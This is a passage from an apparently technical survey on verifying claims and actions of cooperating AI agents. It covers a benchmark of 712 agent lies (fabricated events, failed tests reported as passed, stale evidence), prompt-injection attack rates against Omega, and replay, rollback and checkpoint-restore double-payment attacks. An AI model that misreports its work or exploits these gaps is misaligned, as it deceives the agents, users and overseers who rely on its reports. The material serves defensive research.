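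The proof depends mostly on the assumption about the signer. "No self-attestation", for instance, holds because the signer marks A's reports as A's and B's software never counts such reports as proof. The proof is still useful, because it reduces the large question of whether an agent is telling the truth to a smaller one about a service that contains no language model. But it offers no protection if the signer signs false information.

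### A benchmark with 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages. Of these, 712 are lies in 16 classes, including invented events, failed tests reported as passed, altered records, replays, widened grants and misleading spellings of web addresses. The other 214 are honest messages, true claims in unusual spellings, and variants with the evidence removed or replaced by the agent's own report.

The events behind the messages were real. Test suites passed and failed, programs fetched pages from a local server and wrote files, and the configured approvers answered requests. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened, without using PCM's verdict.

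PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as accept-unproven and accepted 10. In all 10, the evidence was genuine but out of date. In five, the sender cited a passing test run from before the code changed and the suite failed. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version.

For comparison, Ghosh modelled what a receiver could check under plain A2A and under six deployed protocols. SCITT is an IETF framework for logs of signed statements. AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent are payment protocols in which a signed mandate states what the agent may buy.

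| Receiver | What it checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing in the message | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | The signature on the card | 712 |
| Fetch.ai's uAgents | The sender's signature and the recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks, as in ANP | The sender's signature, the recipient, the time and the nonce | 682 |
| SCITT receipts | Whether the cited records are in a known log | 550 |
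| Verifiable Intent | The mandate and its limits | 509 |
| AP2 | The mandate and its limits | 504 |
| PCM | The signature, the grant and a record for each claim | 10 |

The signature results are unsurprising, since a lying agent can sign its own lie. SCITT detects forged records, but it has no rule that connects a record to a claim, so an agent can cite a genuine record of a failed test and say that the test passed. Even a receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 accepted 365 of the lies.

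PCM adds modest overhead. A message with one claim has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. Messages with only a grant take 1.9 kilobytes, and those with three claims take 11.7. Median verification time was 0.8 milliseconds with one verifier and 1.2 with the other. The sender also waits about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records. Message size grows slowly as the log gets longer. A log of a million records adds 16 hashes per record compared with the nine-record log in the refund example, or about 2 kilobytes for an approval with three records.

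### How much the benchmark shows

The 1.4 percent error rate (10 of 712) depends on how many freshness lies the benchmark contains, so it doesn't estimate how often agents' lies would succeed in practice. PCM accepted all 10 of the lies that Ghosh classes as a freshness problem. The rate would have been much higher with 100 such lies and zero with none. Ghosh's 95 percent confidence interval of 0.8 to 2.6 percent doesn't fix this, because the lies weren't a random sample of real traffic.

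Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the classes of lies and used the benchmark to improve PCM. In the first run, with 879 messages, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those did not involve stale evidence. In six of the 13, the sender used Alice's approval of a smaller or different request, such as her approval of 5 dollars to support a 50-dollar refund. In the other seven, the sender exploited the address 127.0.0.1, which different programs read as two different machines. Ghosh fixed both faults, added 47 messages and ran the test again. The final result shows that the repairs work on the attacks that prompted them, but lies chosen by someone else would test PCM better.

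Before the first run, Ghosh set two targets for PCM, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims. He reports that it missed both. PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims, and it rejected two honest messages because a web server had answered "404 not found". The sender had reached the server, as it said, but PCM's log recorded the answer only as a failure.

The comparison with other protocols needs more caution, because Ghosh added the six models after seeing PCM's results and built them from the specifications, without running the protocols' own software. Also, 450 of the 712 lies concern tests, hosts and files, which AP2 and Verifiable Intent were never meant to check. On the 90 lies about grants and other authority, AP2 accepted 21 and PCM none, a much smaller gap than on the full set. But the comparison may also understate how many lies AP2 would accept. Its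 model rejected 63 only because the data lacked values it needed, and might otherwise have accepted as many as 567.

PCM can also mark a message as accept-unproven, a verdict the other protocols lack. The 76 lies it marked this way do not count as accepted, which is fair if B refuses to act on them. If B paid out anyway, 86 of the 712 lies would succeed, or about 12 percent. Whether B can be strict depends on how often honest agents have only their own word to offer. Of 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69 outright and marked 12 as accept-unproven because their senders had not stated that the approval covered the request.

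PCM's main advantage is that a record from a separate executor can reveal that A's tests failed, which no check of A's signature can do. That advantage doesn't depend on these numbers. The benchmark supports the narrower claim that B's software can apply this idea consistently. Two verifiers that share no code gave the same verdict on all 926 messages, after disagreeing on five in an earlier run.

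### Evidence that is out of date

The 10 lies were accepted because in PCM the claim "the tests passed" means only that they passed at some point, and A chooses which records to send.

B can reduce the risk with its own rules. It can refuse evidence whose oldest record is more than a few minutes old, since A can always add newer records. If B knows when the code last changed, it can refuse any test result from before that. If B holds a file, it can verify a claimed hash by computing the hash itself. The benchmark's verdicts used none of these rules.

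Ghosh has also designed two extensions for a later version. In one, the signer adds a pointer to the latest record in A's session, and A has to send every record from the claimed event onwards. B would then see a later failure of the same tests, unless it occurred in another session. Each additional record adds about one kilobyte. In the other extension, the executor fetches a particular version of the code, runs the tests on it and records the version's identifier. B can then compare that identifier with that of the version it is about to install.

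Approvals have a similar weakness, because PCM cannot revoke a grant. If Alice changes her mind ten minutes after approving the refund, A can still use the grant until it expires, which can be up to 24 hours after she gave it. A shorter expiry time limits the damage, but Alice then has to approve more often.

### Who runs the signer

PCM is most convincing when A's owner is honest and A itself is the risk. A hijacked or careless model cannot write to the log, and a log kept by a separate service is harder to corrupt than an agent that reads customers' emails. The signer must be separate from A, because the current version uses one key for messages, grants and checkpoints, and A could forge all three if it could read that key. Witnesses can expose forged checkpoints, but they don't countersign messages or grants.

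Executors need similar trust, and even an honest executor can show only that a command succeeded. Some test programs report success when told to run no tests, and A may be able to edit their settings. B therefore has to decide in advance which test commands to accept.

The guarantee is weaker when A and B belong to different companies. A's company would usually run A's signer and could record an approval that nobody gave. B would then find the claim proven. Witnesses wouldn't notice, since they check only that the log is consistent over time. Ghosh mentions an alternative called Notarized Agents, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt for the action. A's company then no longer controls the record, but every service has to cooperate. B could also ask for hardware evidence of which program the signer runs. This might expose a modified signer, but not an employee of A's company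 who answers in Alice's name.

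## Tracing results to attested components: prototypes

In Ghosh's protocol, B relies on a signer that A's own company usually runs. Several research prototypes run the record-keeping program in a TEE, so B can check which program wrote a record. Some also link each result to the code, model and settings that produced it.

An agent's parts often come from several companies, so a hash of its program alone is not enough to trace its results. Agent A's owner might write A's program, use another company's language model, and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for customer service. A may also look up orders through an outside tool.

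### Omega, from start-up to result

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, one of the most complete of these prototypes. Omega runs agents on rented machines and is designed to protect the agents from the cloud operator. The agents run in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, and the language model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode.

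Giving every agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow, since each one took about 18 seconds to start. Omega therefore puts many agents in one virtual machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level. The platform software runs below it, along with a controller that starts agents, passes their messages and checks their actions. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, so a hijacked agent should be unable to alter the programs that check it.

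Suppose Alice sends a request to an agent on Omega.

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures the monitor.
2. The monitor starts the rest of the platform. Omega measures each piece as it loads and continues only if the value matches a reference stored in the monitor.
3. The platform checks the graphics processor's own attestation report and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. Alice's software sends a nonce. The platform creates a new key pair and asks the processor for signed evidence that contains the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of the new public key.
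5. Alice's software checks all this, and the two sides agree on a key that encrypts her requests.
6. Alice sends her request with a policy and another nonce. If nobody has used this agent before, Omega fetches its code, model, adapter and standard policy from a registry, measures each one and stores the values.
7. The agent does the work. Omega then measures the request, Alice's policy and the result, and combines these new values with the stored ones in a report that it returns with the result.

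The public key hash in step 4 ties the evidence to the connection, which stops the relay attacks described earlier as long as the private key stays secret. Bodea and colleagues call the whole procedure differential attestation because step 7 measures only what is new.

Omega combines the hashes of an agent's parts into one digest, which serves as the agent's identity. In simplified form:

identity = H(code ‖ model ‖ adapter ‖ policy)

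Here H is a hash function, and each item in the brackets is itself a hash. Replacing the adapter changes the identity, so an agent that expects the old value can refuse to deal with the new version. The digest alone doesn't show which part changed, so an auditor also needs the separate hashes.

An outside tool is harder to include. Bodea and colleagues list attestation of tool servers among Omega's defences, but the report in step 7 covers the parts that Omega loads. If A looks up an order on another company's server, Omega can record that A made the call. The other server would need its own TEE and its own evidence to show which program answered.

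### Policy checks and the action log

Omega does not rely on the agent to follow its policy. Every tool call and every message to another agent goes through the controller, which compares it with the rules. The agent can't read or change them. In Omega's policy language, a rule for the refund might look like this:

allow :- endpointIs("payments") ∧ functionIs("refund") ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 200) ∧ le(numCalls("refund"), 1)

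The rule allows one refund of at most 200 dollars, and only through the payments server. If a call breaks the rule, the controller blocks it and sends the agent an error message. A rule can also make the controller ask the user first.

The controller records each action in a log, along with the agent's identity, the input, the context and the policy decision. Each entry carries a number from a counter that only goes up, so the cloud operator can't restore an older copy of the log unnoticed. Omega returns the relevant entries with the result. After a refund, an auditor could see that A ran with a particular model and adapter, that it asked the payments server for 120 dollars, and that a rule allowed the request.

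The auditor can check which program kept this log, which makes it better than one that A's company keeps on an ordinary server. But the log covers only what passes through Omega. If the payments server confirms a refund but never sends the money, Omega records only the confirmation.

### Omega's costs and security tests

Most of the cost comes at the start.

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
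| Attest the platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Attest the model | 15.6 seconds |
| Attest the agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Attest the input and output | About 0.2 seconds |
| Check one tool call against the policy | About 0.04 seconds |

A first request with nothing stored would therefore spend more than 25 seconds on attestation. Later requests can reuse most of the values.

The researchers also had agents carry out tasks on copies of real websites. Excluding measurement time, each step took on average 36 percent longer in Omega than in ordinary containers and 7 percent longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Omega was 5 to 20 percent faster than a set-up with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. A new agent started in about a tenth of a second.

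For the security tests, Bodea and colleagues gave the model simulated tools and put malicious instructions in its context. They ran 20 user prompts in each of five scenarios and repeated this ten times.

| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a legitimate action, such as a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Open forbidden files | 100% | 0% |
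| Use privileged tools | 99.5% | 0% |
| Change what the user asked for | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

The researchers wrote a policy for each attack, so the zeros show that a policy works when its author knows what to forbid. In the last scenario, the user asks the agent to transfer 125 dollars and the injected text tells it to add 1,000. Omega stops the call and asks the user, who has to notice that the amount is wrong.

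These results also provide little evidence about the TEE, because the same rules would block the same calls on an ordinary server. The hardware matters when a cloud operator tries to switch the rules off, and the benchmark did not include that attack. Forough and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that tool servers are easy to impersonate without attestation, but Bodea and colleagues left impersonation out of the benchmark because they consider Omega immune to it by design.

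A more serious gap is that the tested prototype had neither the privilege levels nor the measured start-up in step 2. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent to the running time. That may well be right, but the tests can't show whether a hijacked agent could break into the controller or tamper with the log.

The attestation protocol has stronger support. The team modelled it in Tamarin, which, like ProVerif, checks protocols against a Dolev-Yao attacker. Simplified, the main property is:

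Accept(Alice, r, d, c) ⇒ Execute(d, r, c, a) at an earlier time

The proof shows that if Alice accepts d as the result of her request r, a genuine Omega platform with configuration c computed d for r, using the agent software a specified in r. It also shows that the attacker learns neither r nor d. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are correct and that the connection to the registry is secure. The team modelled steps 4 and 5 separately from steps 6 and 7, so the proof does not rule out flaws in how the two parts fit together.

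### A ledger that several companies share

Omega's log belongs to one platform, but companies working together on a task may want a record that none of them controls. In *BlockA2A*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose anchoring this record in a blockchain, a ledger copied among many parties, who can add entries but not change existing ones. Agents have identifiers that work across companies, and smart contracts, which are programs on the ledger, grant and withdraw permissions.

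Forough and colleagues see this as a complement to TEEs, since attestation shows which code is running and the ledger shows what it did. However, the ledger only shows what somebody recorded. It makes later changes obvious, but it also preserves any false entries.

*InterSAGE* (2026) presents the team's successor system, which replaces the blockchain with general-purpose cryptography so that it can also run on small devices and on machines cut off from the internet. The new system keeps the audit records and adds signed descriptions of tools, so the blockchain was evidently not essential to the aim.

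### Memory shared between attested agents

Two agents in separate confidential virtual machines can't normally share protected memory, even on the same computer. They have to pass messages through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they encrypt and decrypt each message. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes the firmware of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture so that confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, can share memory that the hypervisor can't read.

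1. The firmware gives each realm a unique identifier and includes it in the realm's attestation evidence.
2. The owners of A and B check the evidence of each other's realm and pass the identifier to their own agent.
3. A's realm sets aside some memory and names B's realm as a permitted user, with permission to read or to read and write.
4. B's realm names A's realm and asks to join.
5. The firmware opens the memory to B only if both sides have agreed. A can withdraw access later.

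The identifier matters because Arm's existing firmware recognises a realm by a memory address that the hypervisor chooses. A malicious hypervisor could shut down B after A had checked it and start another program at the same address. Under CAEC, the new program gets a new identifier and can't join.

In the best case, communication took 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through memory that the hypervisor can read. This figure covers only the exchange of data, so an agent that waits seconds for its language model would finish its task only slightly sooner. Sharing one copy of a language model between two realms also reduced the system's memory use by 16.6 to 44.4 percent.

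CAEC gives agent A good evidence of where a message came from if only agent B's realm can write to the shared memory. If three agents can write to it, A can't tell from the memory alone which of them wrote the message. A also can't prove the origin to an auditor, because the message has no signature. Both agents must be on the same machine, which rules out most cooperation between companies.

### Gateways that sign a record of each call

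A company can also leave its agents where they are and put only a gateway in a TEE. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) presents cMCP, an open-source gateway for MCP. The agent sends its tool calls to cMCP, which follows a written policy to allow each call, block it or remove part of it. The attestation evidence includes a hash of the policy, so the company can't change the policy unnoticed after an auditor approves it. cMCP also signs a record of which tools the agent called and the policy decision on each call. An auditor can check the signature and the attestation evidence offline.

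By default, cMCP signs one statement per session, and operators have to turn on per-call statements. The statement covers the gateway but not the tool server, though the developers plan to cover the tool server later. It also covers only traffic that goes through the gateway, so an agent that reaches the payments server by another route leaves no record.

Siddique argues for the approach but acknowledges its limits. cMCP is a developer preview. It can run without a TEE, in which case it provides no hardware attestation. Even with a TEE, the evidence is trustworthy only if nobody with physical access has extracted the attestation keys. The team has tested its verifiers on real evidence from AMD and Intel machines. This shows that the verifiers can read such evidence, but not how well the gateway resists attack.

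### Delegation tokens

None of these records gives an agent permission to act. In A2A 1.0, an agent can pause a task to ask for authorization, and the request travels back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from an agent identity project, the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

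*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) fills this gap with the Agent Identity Protocol. Its tokens consist of blocks, and each agent that passes on a task adds a signed block. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides up work, to research climate policy. The orchestrator gives the job to a specialist, which uses a search tool.

| Block | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user's system | Search and email; up to 500 cents; at most three delegations; expires in 30 minutes |
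| Delegation | The orchestrator | Search only; up to 100 cents; the purpose of the task |
| Completion | The specialist | A hash of the result; actual cost of 3 cents; 1,200 tokens of model use |

The specialist sends the first two blocks with its call. The search server verifies both signatures and applies the limits in both blocks. If P₀ is the set of actions the user allows and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets in later blocks, the specialist may do only what lies in all of them:

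P = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

An extra block can therefore only narrow the authority. The orchestrator can add its block without contacting the user's system, whereas in PCM an agent has to ask the signer for a narrower grant.

The completion block comes last, after the specialist finishes. It shows who reported the result, but by default nobody has checked the report. The orchestrator or an outside reviewer can add a signed confirmation.

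AIP adds very little overhead. A token with five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds to verify, and each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. In a test with an orchestrator and a specialist that both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2.75 seconds, or 0.086 percent. Prakash ran the protocol on one computer, so the figures don't include the delay of fetching keys from other companies over the internet.

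The software rejected all 600 attack attempts, 100 for each of six attacks, which included forged tokens, expired tokens and requests for tools outside the limits. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks. It missed delegations beyond the permitted number and delegations with no stated purpose, because it has no fields for either. AIP checks only that the purpose isn't empty, so an agent could pass the check by writing "task".

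The spending limits cap what each token authorises, but no verifier adds up the spending. The orchestrator could give ten specialists 100 cents each even if the user set a ceiling of 500. Prakash leaves the running total to the software that runs the agents. An attacker who copies a token can also reuse it until it expires, unless another layer prevents this.

### A chain from Alice to the payment tool

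Suppose Alice asks orchestrator A to sort out order 81. A hands the refund to specialist S, and S calls payment tool B. Each runs in its own TEE, checks the next one's evidence and passes on an AIP token.

| Party | What it has verified | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | A's code, model, adapter and policy | A's choice of specialist and its wording of the task |
| A | S's code, model, adapter and policy | S's choice of tool and its account of what the tool did |
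| S | B's program and A's signature on the task | That the task is what Alice wanted, and that B moves the money |
| B | The token's signatures and limits | That S has a good reason for this refund |

Alice has checked A, A has checked S, and S has checked B, but Alice can't conclude that B is trustworthy, because each party applied its own rules. S might accept any payment program that runs on genuine TEE hardware, while Alice would accept only the version her bank has reviewed. S's check then succeeds, and Alice never learns that S's rules were looser than hers.

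Suppose A has verified that S meets requirement R. Before Alice can conclude that S meets R, she needs to know that A accepts only specialists that do, so this rule has to be part of the configuration she measured. She also needs to know that A applied the rule to the S that handled her task, and that S hadn't changed in the meantime. The same conditions apply between S and B.

Alice could instead authorise A to check others on her behalf against her own list of approved measurements. Forough and colleagues say that trust along a chain depends partly on this kind of authority. No current TEE supports such chains by itself, because attestation normally involves one verifier and one machine.

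### What compound attestation would have to carry

Compound attestation would combine the evidence from a whole chain into something Alice could check. Forough and colleagues list execution integrity, provenance, freshness, revocation and the scope of delegation among its requirements, and they know of no scheme that covers them all. For the refund, the combined evidence would need at least:

- the measurements of A, S and B, each tied to the connection that carried the task
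- hashes of what each one received and returned, so that B's reply to S can't differ from the reply S claims to have received
- the authority that each one held, as in an AIP token
- nonces or times that show the evidence was current when the money moved
- proof that nobody had revoked a key, a permission or a software version
- the rules by which each party accepted the next

The Omega prototype covers the measurements and hashes for agents on one platform, where a single controller sees every message. The AIP prototype covers authority between companies but doesn't measure any software. Attaching an AIP token to an Omega report wouldn't alone show that the agent Omega measured is the one that signed the token. To show that, the evidence would have to include the agent's signing key.

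The check also has to be fast. Based on Omega's figures, attesting two agents on separate platforms, each with its own model, would take about 51 seconds if neither had stored any measurements. With stored measurements it would take less than half a second, but Alice would be relying on ones that might be hours old.

### The survey's coverage table

In their May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues rated seven systems on nine security goals. Omega, CAEC, BlockA2A and AttestMCP deal with agents. The other three protect single exchanges with a language model. TEESlice keeps the most sensitive layers of a model in a TEE, CMIF processes the user's words in a TEE on the user's side before sending them to a server, and TEECHAT runs a chat model in a confidential virtual machine. The table gives the ratings for four of those goals. The survey treats message authenticity, provenance and freshness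 as matters of coordination between agents, and side-channel resistance as a concern for every part of an agent.

| System | Message authenticity | Provenance | Freshness | Side-channel resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | None | None | None | None |
| CMIF | None | None | None | Partial |
| TEECHAT | None | None | None | Partial |
| Omega | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| AttestMCP | Full | Full | Partial | None |
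| CAEC | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| BlockA2A | Partial | Full | Partial | None |

No system gets a full rating for freshness or side-channel resistance. A full rating means only that a paper describes a mechanism aimed directly at the goal, whether or not anyone has tested it against an attacker.

Some of the survey's ratings are generous. Omega gets partial credit for side-channel resistance, although Bodea and colleagues state that it does not defend against side-channel attacks. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude hardware side channels, but their system, CAEC, gets no credit. Forough and colleagues describe AttestMCP as backed by a TEE, but later in the survey they treat combining it with TEE attestation as an unsolved problem. AttestMCP's full rating for provenance is also hard to justify, because Maloyan and Namiot's design labels the origin of messages but can't trace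 a claim once a model has paraphrased it. Two of the survey's three authors also worked on CAEC, though CAEC's ratings don't look inflated.

Correcting these ratings would leave only CMIF and TEECHAT with any credit for side-channel resistance, and neither was built for agents that work together.

### Right measurement, wrong answer

The property that Bodea and colleagues proved for Omega concerns where a result came from and doesn't require d to be a good answer to r. In their tests, the smallest of their three models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, made the correct tool call for 76 percent of prompts when nobody attacked it. The code, model and adapter were the same for the other 24 percent, so the measurements of those components would have matched too.

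Policies don't close this gap. With malicious text in its context, the largest model, GPT OSS 120B, made the correct call for 71.2 percent of prompts. Omega's policies raised this to 81 percent, because an error message sometimes led the model back to its task. The policies prevented the forbidden actions in the tests, but in almost a fifth of cases the agent still didn't do what the user asked.

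The user's intent is harder still to verify. When Alice writes "sort out order 81", she may want a replacement for a broken lamp. A might read this as a refund request and pass it to S with a limit of 200 dollars. S stays within the limit, B finds every signature valid, and all three run the approved software, but Alice gets a refund of 120 dollars instead of a new lamp. Forough and colleagues conclude that even compound attestation could show only which code ran at each step, not whether Alice's meaning was preserved.

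Alice can protect the part of her intent that she can state as a rule. If her policy on Omega required her approval for every refund, she would see the mistake before B paid, and the report would show that the rule was in force. For everything else, the record is most useful after something goes wrong. If A's owner finds that an adapter tends to turn requests for replacements into refunds, the owner can use the adapter's hash to find every order it handled.

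## Freshness: attestation rules and timing experiments

The records in these prototypes describe an agent at one moment. If A's owner installs a new adapter a minute later, the signature on the evidence payment service B already has remains valid. The signature on Alice's approval also remains valid after she changes her mind. Four things can go stale in an exchange between agents, and each needs its own check.

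| What goes stale | Example | What B can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation evidence | A's owner changed the adapter after the hardware signed the evidence | The age of the evidence, or a nonce that B chose |
| Delegated authority | Alice withdrew her approval at noon | The expiry time and a list of withdrawn permissions |
| A message | Someone sends yesterday's refund request again | The time and nonce in the message |
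| A returned result | The tests passed on Monday and the code changed on Tuesday | Which version of the code the tests ran on |

A new message can carry an old result. For example, Ghosh's verifier accepted ten lies that relied on old results. Injective agreement rules out replays but doesn't limit how late a message can arrive.

### Timestamps, nonces and epoch identifiers

RFC 9334, the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, defines evidence as fresh if its claims still describe the latest state of the machine. To be fresh, an attestation result must also be based on the verifier's latest policy and reference values. Suppose a verifier approves a machine at nine and receives a report at ten that the machine's software has a serious flaw. The nine o'clock result is then stale, although the machine has not changed.

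The document describes three ways to establish when evidence was made. With timestamps, A's hardware signs the current time along with its claims. With nonces, A's hardware signs the verifier's random number along with the claims, so the signature must be newer than that number. With epoch identifiers, a separate distributor regularly sends everyone the same new identifier, and A includes the latest one in its evidence.

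| Method | Clock it needs | State it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Trustworthy, synchronised clocks on both sides | None for the age check |
| Nonce | Only the checking side's own clock | Every nonce still awaiting an answer |
| Epoch identifier | Only the distributor's clock | A few recent identifiers, however many agents take part |

Timestamps save a round trip, but many TEEs have no internal clock, and the cloud operator controls the external one. An operator who sets A's clock a day ahead can collect evidence today that will look fresh tomorrow. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) note in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* that current attestation technology commonly uses nonces.

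Epoch identifiers suit large groups of agents, but they make the distributor a target. An attacker who can forge identifiers can keep everyone in the same epoch indefinitely. Authenticating the identifiers prevents this, and numbering them reveals any that go missing. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying the identifiers, and a verifier that receives them late may accept evidence from before an attacker took over A.

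A nonce also dates only the signature. A's hardware may have measured the configuration at start-up, stored the value, and signed it much later. The IETF document therefore gives a second test, for cases where the verifier trusts A's hardware to report how long it held the value:

(r − s) + (g − v) < W

Here s is when the verifier sent the nonce, and r is when it appraised the evidence. A's hardware measured the value at v and signed it at g, and W is the greatest age the verifier accepts. If the nonce exchange took 2 seconds (r − s) and A had stored the value for 600 seconds before signing it (g − v), the value could be 602 seconds old. The verifier's clock measures the first interval and A's clock measures the second, so the clocks don't have to agree.

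### The acceptance rule and the gap after it

For messages, B usually combines a timestamp with a nonce. It accepts a message with time t and nonce n only if

now − t ≤ W and n is not in S

where S is the set of nonces B has already seen. B should also reject times in the future, apart from a small allowance for clock error. After accepting a message, B adds n to S. The time limit lets B forget old nonces, since a message older than W fails anyway. The nonce stops replays within W.

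B acts some time after it applies the rule. Suppose B allows evidence up to 5 minutes old, accepts A's evidence when it is 4 minutes old, and keeps the connection open for an hour. A refund at the end of that hour relies on evidence that is 64 minutes old. The IETF document addresses this by checking the age against the limit again when the operation takes place. The refund then relies on evidence at most 5 minutes old, but A's configuration can still change within those minutes. According to the document, some such race is always possible.

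Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It also affects agents that never use attestation, because an agent may read and approve a file, then act after someone has replaced it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 user tasks for this flaw. Their defences cut the attack window by 95 percent, but the share of executed runs with such a flaw fell only from 12 to 8 percent. A shorter window gives an attacker less time but doesn't remove the flaw. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

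### AttestMCP's nonce memory and revocation times

Maloyan and Namiot put numbers on the acceptance rule in AttestMCP, their extension of MCP. A client accepts a message for 30 seconds and remembers 1,000 nonces per server. Those two limits fit together only up to a certain rate. The following is a calculation from their settings, not something they measured:

1,000 nonces ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 33 messages per second

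At 50 messages a second, the client's memory holds only the nonces from the last 20 seconds. If the client drops its oldest nonces to make room, an attacker can replay any message between 20 and 30 seconds old, because the timestamp is still valid and the client no longer has the nonce. At 100 messages a second, the range widens to between 10 and 30 seconds. Maloyan and Namiot don't specify what a client does when its memory is full. It could refuse new messages instead, which would stop the replay but also block legitimate messages.

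A single agent that waits for its language model between calls will rarely receive 33 messages a second from one server, but a gateway that handles several hundred agents might. The fix takes little memory, because the client only has to keep each nonce until its timestamp expires. At 1,000 messages a second, that means 30,000 nonces of 32 bytes, or just under a megabyte. The client should also check the MAC before it stores a nonce. Otherwise, anyone who can reach the client could fill its memory with nonces from forged messages.

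None of this stops a thief with a server's key from writing new messages with new nonces. The client then depends on the authority that issued the server's certificate to revoke it, which means announcing that the certificate is no longer valid. Maloyan and Namiot propose that authorities revoke a certificate within 4 hours in an emergency, such as a hijacked account at a package registry, and within 24 hours otherwise. Each server would also present a signed status report on its certificate and renew the report every hour.

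AttestMCP can reject a copied message after 30 seconds, but it may take hours to shut out a stolen key. If clients accept a status report for the full hour, a thief could keep using the key for about 5 hours after someone reports an emergency, and for about 25 hours in an ordinary case. These figures exclude the time before anyone notices the theft.

These delays are a large improvement on having no revocation, since the sample certificate in the paper is valid for 365 days. But they are targets for a service that doesn't exist yet, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge the burden on an ecosystem that relies on volunteers. Certificates that last only an hour would reduce the need for revocation, but every server would have to contact its authority every hour, and an outage at the authority would shut out honest servers too.

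### Rollback of stored state

B can follow the acceptance rule and still pay twice if it loses its record of past payments. Suppose B runs in a TEE and keeps that record on an encrypted disk, Alice's approval is valid for an hour, and the cloud operator is dishonest.

1. B pays the 120 dollars and writes the refund to disk.
2. The operator crashes B's virtual machine, which clears its memory.
3. The operator replaces the disk with a copy from before the refund.
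4. B restarts and receives a second request that relies on the same approval.
5. B finds no record of a refund on order 81 and pays again.

Encryption doesn't prevent a rollback because the old copy of the disk is genuine and its integrity data match. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a running program can detect a rollback by comparing the disk with checksums in its protected memory. A crash erases those checksums, so the restarted program can't tell the attack from an ordinary power failure. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) likewise notes that a TEE's protection applies only while the program is running.

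New evidence may not expose the attack either, because the hardware measures the code and configuration it loads, and neither has changed. A's nonce proves that B's hardware signed the evidence just now, but the signature doesn't cover the age of the data on B's disk. Forough and colleagues warn that an agent can appear correctly attested while it works from old state. They list its memory, delegated tasks and audit logs among the things at risk.

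Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. Detection stops B from running on old data, for instance by comparing the disk with a counter that only goes up, like the one in Omega's log. If B can't recover the missing data, the attack still causes an outage. Resistance also restores the data. Rollbaccine does this by copying disk writes to other machines. It added at most 19 percent overhead in most tests, but an email workload that constantly forces data to disk lost 71 percent of its throughput. TEE-Rex, an algorithm by Keshavarzi and colleagues, recovers state from other copies of a service without durable storage or trusted counters, as long as rollbacks are infrequent enough.

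If B pays before its record of the payment reaches the disk, the operator can crash B in between, and the record is lost without any rollback. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) includes in its threat model an attacker who can delay or crash a program so that it loses unsaved updates. So B should force a record to disk before it sends the money, and after a restart ask the bank about any payment still marked as unfinished.

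### Agents that return to an earlier checkpoint

Agents can end up in an outdated state even if the cloud operator is honest. LangGraph, Claude Code and other agent software save checkpoints, and after an error the user or the software can restore an earlier one. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo payments or emails that the agent has already sent.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested whether restoring an agent from a checkpoint could make it repeat a payment. They used Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected any transfer whose reference number it had already seen. In the attack, the agent pays Bob and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again, but its model generates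 a new reference number, so the bank treats the transfer as new. Double payments occurred in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

This weakens the usual protection against repeated requests. A refund tool that pays once per reference number is safe only if a retry uses the same number. Ordinary software, instead of the model, could derive the number from the order and Alice's approval.

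Restoring an agent can also make a single-use approval reusable. An agent restored to the moment after Alice's approval holds her token again and has no record of using it. The simulated service accepted both attempts at reuse when it checked only the token's signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. The samples are tiny, but the result follows directly from how the two versions of the service work. Zheng and colleagues also propose logging irreversible calls and having a second language model compare the agent's new calls with the log after a restore, but they have not yet built this.

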